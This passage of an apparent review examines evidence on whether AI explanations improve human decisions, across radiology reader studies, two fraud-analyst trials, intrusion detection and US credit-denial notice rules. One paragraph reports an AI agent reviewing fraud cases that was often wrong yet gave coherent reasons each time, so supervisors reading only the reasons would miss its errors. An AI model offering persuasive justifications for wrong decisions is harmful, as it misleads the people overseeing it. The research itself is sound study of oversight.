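Clinicians who recognised the bias and ignored the model would have stayed near their baseline. With the heatmaps, clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points they had lost, an improvement that Healthcare Dive reports was not significant. The biased predictions caused the harm, which the heatmaps did not worsen but failed to prevent.

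Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation conveys. A heatmap shows a location, and the viewer has to infer the reason. To detect the age bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, connect it with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. The clinician could just as naturally assume that the heatmap was imprecise, since many real heatmaps spread well beyond the finding.

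### Boxes and example images

A diagnosis can also be explained without a heatmap. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) discusses an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in 2024, that compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. In the experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI assistant. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, and made it right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

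One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses:

| Advice | Boxes on the X-ray | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

When the advice was correct, physicians did clearly better with boxes than with example images. The largest gap was for a rib fracture, which 64 per cent diagnosed with a box and 46 per cent with an example image. A box shows where to look, which helps when a finding is easy to miss. When the advice was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly, but only 429 diagnoses followed wrong advice, compared with 1,306 after correct advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

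If we take the figures at face value and $p$ is the share of advice that is correct, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses overall when

$$7.5\,p > 2.5\,(1 - p)$$

This holds whenever the advice is right more than a quarter of the time. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in medicine, and the 2.5 could be far from the true value.

Prinster and colleagues also measured simple trust, or how quickly a physician agrees with the advice. Boxes increased it whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 seconds on advice with an example image. Prinster and colleagues interpret this as physicians tending to rely on the advice without verifying it, but a box may simply be quicker to check than a second X-ray. The physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the groups,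 so a questionnaire would probably not have revealed the effect.

### What the explanation adds to the prediction

Every physician in that experiment saw some explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better than advice alone. The same comparison is missing from *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018), the anaesthesia study that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss. Its system, Prescience, was trained on records of about 50,000 operations to predict hypoxaemia (low oxygen in the blood).

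Prescience shows the risk as a product of factors. In one example, a patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the usual. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2.

The five anaesthesiologists had Prescience's help on about half the cases. The scores below measure how often a case with hypoxaemia ranked above a case without it, so 0.5 is chance.

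| Who made the prediction | Before the operation | During the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with risk and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The table has no row for anaesthesiologists who saw the risk without the explanation. If they had scored 0.70 before the operation, the explanation would have added 0.06. If they had scored 0.76, it would have added nothing, and if they had scored 0.80, it would have lowered their score. Any of these is possible, because an anaesthesiologist who copied the risk alone would have scored 0.83. Lundberg and colleagues note that doctors who departed from the system's estimate were more likely to be wrong than right.

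The explanation could still help an anaesthesiologist decide what to do, for example by pointing to a low breath volume that can be corrected. But the experiment measured only prediction. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a more informative design. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose without help, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw the explanation. In ten cases the explanation was a placebo, with its features and scores shuffled.

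### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly support the Michigan trial's finding that heatmaps do little to protect clinicians from wrong predictions. The broadest evidence comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations.

One of these studies made the comparison that Lundberg and colleagues left out. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the heatmap was added. Only the first increase was significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmap, 31 per cent were wrong.

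The review's total of positive studies overstates what explanations contribute. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions as positive. They include the neurosurgery study because of its rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of those had positive results. Both used designs intended to make clinicians deliberate, such as presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

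Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main analysis because its explanations were designed by hand. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added.

Giving clinicians more detail can also make their decisions worse. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores from the AI increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made the clinicians slower and less likely to agree with the AI.

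In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used the opposite order, showing the heatmap before the diagnosis. They asked 94 radiographers and students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap, and again after learning the AI's diagnosis. When an abnormality was present, accuracy fell from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent with the heatmap and rose to 72.4 per cent with the diagnosis. Even when the AI was correct, the heatmap alone made no difference on average. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so these results apply to a poor model. Students changed their minds after a heatmap more often than qualified radiographers did.

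A smaller survey also provides evidence against heatmaps, though weaker evidence. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students eight kinds of explanation. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps and found them harder to understand than no explanation. However, each kind of explanation came with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so the differences may be due to the particular X-rays.

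The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from a slightly older paper, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on X-rays without, was 83.8 per cent for radiologists who saw heatmaps and 79.1 per cent for those who saw only the predictions. Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the disease, so the gain must have come from the X-rays without lesions, where accuracy would have risen from about 68 to 77 per cent. The heatmaps apparently helped radiologists dismiss false alarms.

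This result is compatible with the Michigan trial, because the radiologists had an easier kind of error to detect. If a model reports a lesion and highlights a spot, a radiologist can look there for the lesion. A clinician can't check for a shortcut based on age this way. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study about cancer staging, similarly reports that one type of explanation helped radiologists verify individual lesions and find local errors, but didn't let them assess the overall logic of the classification.

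### What vignettes leave out

A clinician reading a vignette can't examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment works, any of which might expose a wrong prediction. On the other hand, clinicians on a busy ward have less time to question a prediction. Decisions about vignettes also have no consequences for a patient, and participants may not use proper equipment. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, 43 per cent took part on a mobile phone.

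*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that researchers also decide how often the advice is wrong. In a mammography experiment it discusses, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones to establish credibility. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The experiment measured over-reliance on suggestions that readers only believed came from an AI. In practice, errors may be rarer, which gives clinicians less reason to stay alert, and years of use may teach them when to distrust a system.

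Some studies have used settings closer to clinical practice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used a simulated intensive care unit, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Physicians prescribed fluids and drugs for six cases of sepsis. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. In an emergency department that used AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on real patients' chest X-rays, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. But another study in live practice, across three centres, reported a significant improvement, so the setting and the specialty probably matter.

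Testing with prepared images also leaves out the work of obtaining them. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy varied from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator, and the operators' recommendations for biopsy did not improve.

### Who could use a heatmap to find a bias

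The same heatmap may be more useful to a developer than to a doctor. A clinician can easily dismiss highlighted bone on one X-ray, but a developer who compares heatmaps from a hundred patients over 80 would see the pattern repeat. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that predicted deaths and was found, on closer inspection, to rely on visits from a priest. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends looking for systematic bias in explanations of the model as a whole, for instance by checking whether age or race has too much influence. Looking for bias with heatmaps only works if they are faithful, which the chest X-ray tests often put in doubt.

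A heatmap that fits doctors' expectations may simply be more persuasive. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that clinicians trusted the AI more when its reasons overlapped with their own, although the correlation was very weak (0.087). Hospitals can measure whether this leads to errors. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often a correct diagnosis became a wrong one.

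## Fraud review: two trials with the same analysts and different conclusions

Most of the trials with doctors used written cases or prepared images, and the researchers decided how often the AI was wrong. Fraud review allows a more realistic trial because analysts can do their usual work on real past purchases, and the merchant has since learned which purchases were fraudulent.

Two trials used the same large online merchant and the same three professional analysts. The merchant's model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves purchases below 500 and declines those above 617. The analysts review the ones in between, where the model is least certain, by looking at the addresses, the items bought, the device and the customer's history.

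### The first trial

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts information in three stages: first the transaction data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they pointed away from it. The explanation methods were a version of SHAP for tree models, LIME, and TreeInterpreter, which credits each feature with the changes in estimated risk where the trees split on it.

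| Information shown | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Legitimate purchases declined (%) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

About half of the purchases were fraudulent, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above that level. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy, mostly because analysts declined fewer legitimate purchases.

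This is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second trial, describe the gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Jesus and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the gains over the score alone were 5.5 to 8.7 points. The analysts were still most accurate when they saw neither the score nor an explanation.

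Part of the drop in accuracy with the score comes from the sampling. The published percentages imply that 46 per cent of the purchases in the first stage were fraudulent and 53 per cent in the second. Since the analysts missed most of the fraud, a sample with more fraud lowers their accuracy. If half the purchases in each stage had been fraudulent, accuracy would have been about 60 per cent in the first and 53 per cent in the second, a gap of 7 points instead of 11.

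The three methods often attributed the same score to different features. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their listed features. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 90 per cent of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly. Yet the analysts' accuracy differed by only about 3 points between the methods, so the content of the explanations may hardly have mattered. The trial could not test this because it had no placebo explanations.

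### What the second trial changed

Four of the researchers from the first trial also worked on the second. They used purchases the analysts had not seen before and brought the set-up closer to the analysts' normal work.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the real rate |
| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy and error rates | Money lost through errors |
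| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Purchases per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant features |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | With all three analysts |

The fraud rate matters because it determines how accurate an analyst can be without stopping any fraud. When 15 per cent of purchases are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85 per cent of the time. None of the conditions in the second trial reached that accuracy.

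Escalation sends a purchase to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. The trial assumed that the senior analyst always decides correctly but takes 600 seconds. Analysts could therefore escalate a purchase when they were unsure, but the review would take longer.

### Percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the quality of decisions by percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. For purchases of value $v_i$,

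$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{blocked sales}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{missed frauds}} c\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate purchases}} (1 + \lambda)\,v_i}$$

A blocked sale is a legitimate purchase that the analyst declined. The constant $\lambda = 3$ means that a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one. The customer abandons the current purchase with probability $\beta = 0.5$, rather than paying another way, and never returns with probability $\delta = 0.1$. The cost of a missed fraud, $c$, is 3 times its value and covers the lost item, the refund, card fees, and longer-term effects such as attracting more fraud.

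For a purchase of $100, the two errors cost

$$\text{missed fraud: } 3 \times 100 = 300 \text{ dollars}, \qquad \text{blocked sale: } (0.5 + 0.1 \times 3) \times 100 = 80 \text{ dollars}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The 85 legitimate purchases could bring in $85 \times 4 \times 100 = 34{,}000$ dollars, including future business. Each missed fraud adds 0.88 percentage points to the regret, and each blocked sale adds 0.24. The regret is 13.2 per cent if the analyst approves everything and 20 per cent if the analyst declines everything.

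The published formula has a sign error. It uses $\alpha$ in place of the $c$ above and sets $\alpha$ to −3. With a negative cost, every missed fraud would reduce the regret, and approving everything would give a regret of −13.2 per cent, which is better than making no mistakes. The error probably comes from the definition of regret as 1 minus realised revenue divided by possible revenue. A missed fraud counts as −3 times its value in realised revenue, but subtracting that revenue makes the term positive, so the formula needs $-\alpha$.

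The reported results fit a positive cost. With a positive cost and purchases of equal value, the analysts' error rates with the score alone imply a regret of about 9.1 per cent, close to the reported 8.9 per cent. The cost as printed would give about −4.3 per cent.

### No better decisions, and slower ones

| Information shown | Regret (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Legitimate purchases declined (%) | Escalated (%) |
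|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 2.2 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

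None of the real explanations differed significantly from the score alone in regret, error rates or escalations. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by 16 and 14 seconds.

LIME would have ranked first in a trial that measured only accuracy, but it had the worst regret. With LIME, the analysts blocked fewer sales but missed more fraud, and a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked sale of the same value.

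The times include the 600-second penalty for escalation, so they reflect how often analysts escalated as well as how quickly they worked. The score reduced the time per decision by 28 seconds compared with the data alone, but about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations rather than faster reading. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds, about 6 of which came from only five more escalations among 500 purchases.

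The analysts felt that the explanations helped. They were "sure" of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone, and they rated the available information more highly. If the trial had relied on a questionnaire, its results would have favored using the explanations.

### Why the conclusions differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their more realistic design, especially the new measure. To show how much the measure matters, the table below applies it to both trials, using each trial's published error rates, a fraud rate of 15 per cent and the same value for every purchase.

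| Information shown | Approximate regret, first trial (%) | Approximate regret, second trial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Data and score | 13.8 | 9.1 |
| With SHAP | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| With LIME | 11.7 | 9.7 |

Even on this measure, explanations look helpful in the first trial and unhelpful in the second, so the change of measure can't account for the whole difference. The analysts' performance with the score alone changed most. They caught 25 per cent of the fraud that way in the first trial and 49 per cent in the second. The explanations in the first trial may have looked good mainly because the analysts did badly with the score alone.

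It isn't clear why the group did so much better in the second trial, which changed the mix of purchases, the options and the sample size all at once. Chance may also have contributed. Finding out which change mattered would require trials that each make only one of them.

The calculation also shows how much regret depends on a few expensive purchases. If every purchase had the same value, LIME would have a regret of 9.7 per cent and the random explanations 10.1 per cent. The reported figures, which use the real values, reverse the order, at 11.6 and 9.0 per cent. The merchant cares about the value of each purchase, but a measure that reflects it needs a larger sample to give a stable ranking.

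### What the placebos show

The two placebo conditions used the same display as the real explanations. One listed features chosen at random. The other listed details with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the IP address. If the real explanations and the placebos had improved decisions equally, the improvement would have come from the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

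The real methods brought no improvement. Regret was 9.7 to 11.6 per cent with them, compared with 9.0 per cent for the placebo that showed random features and 9.7 per cent for the one that showed irrelevant features. With the placebos, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information lower than when they had only the raw data, although the same data was still on the screen. The content of an explanation therefore affected how the analysts felt about a decision, but there was no sign that it improved the decision.

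An experienced analyst can easily tell that the seconds on a clock are irrelevant, so these placebos were unlike medical ones, which patients can't tell from the real treatment. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a more convincing placebo, a written explanation that a language model had produced for a different case. Some participants received one when judging how large a model's error was. All participants also saw the features, SHAP scores and performance figures.

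| Written explanation | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 3.81 |
| For this case | 47.9 | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 45.8 | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Confidence rose with the genuine text and almost as much with the mismatched text, although the second increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Apparently, a fluent explanation can reassure people even when it describes the wrong case, which a list of obviously irrelevant features can't do.

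Placebo explanations sometimes improve decisions too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive reviews. Their decisions improved with LIME heatmaps and with similar examples, but also with heatmaps that highlighted random words. Without the random heatmaps, a researcher could have credited LIME's choice of words with the whole improvement. On a different task, judging the sentiment of reviews, explanations added little to what people already knew, and performance hardly improved.

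The effect of placebo explanations on trust also varies between experiments. In one experiment reviewed in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), placebo explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither faithful nor random explanations raised users' reported trust. But when the classifier was right 76 per cent of the time, users' behaviour showed the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

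### How much the second trial can rule out

The trial does not support adding these explanations to the merchant's system, but it does not prove that they are useless. With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions, so they randomly assigned purchases instead. A regression that adjusted for differences between the analysts and the value of each purchase confirmed the results on decision time. The regression can't show how other analysts would behave, and a beginner might benefit more than someone who already knows where to look.

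The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, first with the data alone, then with the score, then with explanations, beginning with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Over the experiment, the share of purchases they approved rose from 72 to 86 per cent, and the share they escalated fell from 5.9 to 1.6 per cent. They may have become tired, or more relaxed because nobody told them about their mistakes. Either could explain why they caught less fraud in the later conditions, whatever the explanations contained.

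The order affects other comparisons too. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with random explanations because TreeSHAP came first, and they had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the random ones. Practice may also explain some of the time analysts saved with the score, which always came after the data alone. Practice is less likely to explain why confidence rose with real explanations, since confidence fell again when the placebos came at the end.

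The results come from one merchant and from purchases the model was unsure about. A list of reasons might be more useful when the model is confident but wrong. Each condition also contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference between catching 49 and 39 per cent of them is about eight purchases.

Showing that explanations make no practical difference requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter and tests whether the true difference is smaller. Amarasinghe and colleagues do not report one, but *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports one in a simpler setting.

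In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model was right to predict that a person earned over $50,000 a year. They answered once with the model's confidence score and again after seeing a SHAP explanation. Accuracy was 59 per cent before and 61 per cent after, and the test ruled out a difference of 5 points or more. The explanations did not meaningfully change reported mental effort either.

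This is better evidence of no benefit than a non-significant result, but it comes from students judging incomes from five features. The students may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given. A second experiment avoided that problem by showing each case to one group with the explanation and to another without it. Across the experiments, Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference in performance.

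In written reflections on the first experiment, the students cited the person's details most often, followed by the model's confidence. They often took an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction was correct. The chest X-ray results give reason to distrust this habit.

### What analysts asked for, and what came later

In interviews after the second trial, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and they wanted the interface to use the explanations to direct them to the relevant information. They did not ask for a better list of features.

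An earlier tool for a large Dutch bank offers something close to the first request. The tool, described by Weerts and the same colleagues in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), shows the analyst a map of similar past cases, coloured by whether each was fraud. It can treat purchases with similar SHAP scores as similar, using the scores to find comparable cases rather than listing them for the analyst. If most of the similar cases were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert. Simulated users often did best when similarity was based on SHAP scores. The bank's analysts found the tool useful and easy to use, but the usability test did not establish whether they made better decisions.

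More recent systems often put the scores into words. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system that detects money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Its analysts found SHAP charts slow to read because they had to know what each feature meant. They reported that summaries written by a language model reduced the time they needed to form a first idea of whether an alert deserved investigation. The paper reports the analysts' opinions from real use but does not compare their decisions. In the merchant's trial, analysts had also liked explanations that did not improve their decisions. Gonzalez and Amo plan a fraud detection experiment that will measure trust rather than decisions.

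A language model can also do the review. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave an AI agent uncertain cases from a simulated payment dataset. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate cases, the agent was right 65.0 per cent of the time, while a simple cut-off on the classifier's score was right 71.7 per cent of the time. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, but it gave a coherent reason each time, so a supervisor who read only the reasons would have been unlikely to notice the errors.

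### A cheaper check against expert lists

Trials with professional analysts are expensive, so some researchers compare explanations with expert knowledge instead. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (Alquliti, Karafili and Kang, 2025) does this for intrusion detection, where a model classifies network traffic as normal or as a type of attack.

They listed the expected features for each type of attack using two public security references, MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues attackers' techniques, and MITRE D3FEND, which catalogues defences. The two basic scores are precision and recall, as for the chest X-ray heatmaps, but calculated over features instead of pixels. If an explanation names five features and two of them are on a list of ten, precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.2. A third score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.27.

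Alquliti and colleagues applied the scores to SHAP explanations of three detectors trained on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic. The table gives the average recall. The last column estimates the recall from choosing features at random, given that the dataset describes each connection with about 80 features.

| Features in the explanation | Random forest | Deep neural network | Convolutional and sequential network | Random choice |
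|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The paper concludes that the two neural networks have better explanations than the random forest, whose short explanations matched the expert lists no better than chance. But SHAP produced the explanations for all three detectors, so the difference may come from the detectors themselves. The random forest may detect attacks using features that the experts did not list.

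These scores measure plausibility, as does the overlap between heatmaps and radiologists' outlines, because they are calculated without testing what the detector does. A program that printed the expert list for the predicted attack would score 1 without examining the detector.

The expert lists also have gaps. The procedure produced no features for two types of attack, infiltration and bots, so recall for these was zero whatever the explanation contained. The class averages cover only attacks that the detector classified correctly, so they leave out false alarms, which an analyst has to recognise and dismiss.

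In the merchant's trial, this kind of check would have scored the irrelevant explanations 0. That score would have matched the analysts' low opinion of them but would not have predicted that regret would be about the same as with TreeSHAP.

A low score can still be a useful warning to a developer, since a detector that relies on unexpected features may have learned a quirk of its training data. To find out, the developer would have to change those features and run the detector again.

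## Credit denials: fitting the test of faithfulness to a legal notice

The fraud analysts could ignore an explanation and look at the purchase themselves. A rejected loan applicant usually can't see the model and has only what the lender discloses. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the denial in an adverse action notice. A lender that uses machine learning can select these reasons with a feature attribution, so whether the attribution is faithful is also a legal question.

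### What the notice must contain

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. The duty covers rejected applications, closed accounts, worse terms on an existing account and refusals to raise a credit limit. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons have to be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score.

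The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. Several points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* affect how a lender can use attributions:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
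- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the denial, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The rule therefore requires the explanation to be faithful even when that makes it less plausible.

The interpretation gives two examples of how a lender can select reasons, but does not require any one method. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The first example takes the average over applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing score, and the second takes it over all applicants. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. If an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and the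 comparison group averages 25, the gap is 15, and the factors with the largest gaps become the reasons. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to divide the difference between the applicant's total score and the group's average among the factors.

### The legal position in 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the notice rules apply whatever technology a lender uses, including complex algorithms, and that not understanding one's own model is no defence. An endnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

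On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular along with 66 other guidance documents, including a 2023 circular on sample notice forms. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) explains that the agency wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting back its enforcement. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and does not discuss the circular's reading of the law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so the withdrawal did not end it.

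A new rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and tightened the conditions for special-purpose credit programmes. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes these changes and still lists adverse action notices among the subjects it covers. Lenders therefore still owe applicants accurate reasons, but they have less guidance on complex models and probably face less federal enforcement.

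### Early tests of commercial tools

Companies were selling tools to explain credit models before the CFPB withdrew its guidance. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) evaluated tools from seven of these companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. They worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and first published the research in April 2022. They tested the tools on a range of lending models created for the study. According to FinRegLab, one of the checks was whether different tools gave consistent information when used to answer the same question about the same model.

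The study is now mainly of historical interest because the tools and models have had years to change. Consistency between tools is also only indirect evidence of accuracy, since two tools can agree because they compare the applicant with the same unsuitable reference. A lender that wants to validate the reasons it gives for a denial needs to choose a test that checks them against the model itself.

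### Three choices in a test of faithfulness

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break this decision into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ for an input $x$ is

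$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{x' \sim \nu}\big[\,\ell\big(s(x),\, s(x')\big)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained, $\nu$ determines the altered inputs $x'$, $\ell$ judges the model's response, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the judgements. The explanation enters through $\nu$, $\ell$ or both. The formula covers tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes retraining tests such as ROAR. Five common measures fit it as follows:

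| Measure | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The score changes by the amount the attribution predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features set to a baseline | The score falls more for sets with a higher total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score falls a lot | One comparison |
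| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Features restored in ranked order | The score is high early on | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, here called A, B, C and D, to show that these choices can reverse a ranking. The model's score is 20 with all four features present. Removing A alone lowers it by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. The relevant scores with only two features present are 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D.

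They compare three attributions. If the test removes one feature at a time, infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the fall in the score when that feature is removed. The other two measures use only the two highest-ranked features.

| Attribution of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
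|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure. The attribution that selects A and B predicts exactly the effect of removing any one feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures. A matters a lot when the other features are present, but A and B alone give a score of only 1.

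The example proves that reversals are possible but not that they are common. In Barr and colleagues' tests on real tabular data, two of the three measures gave the same top three combinations every time.

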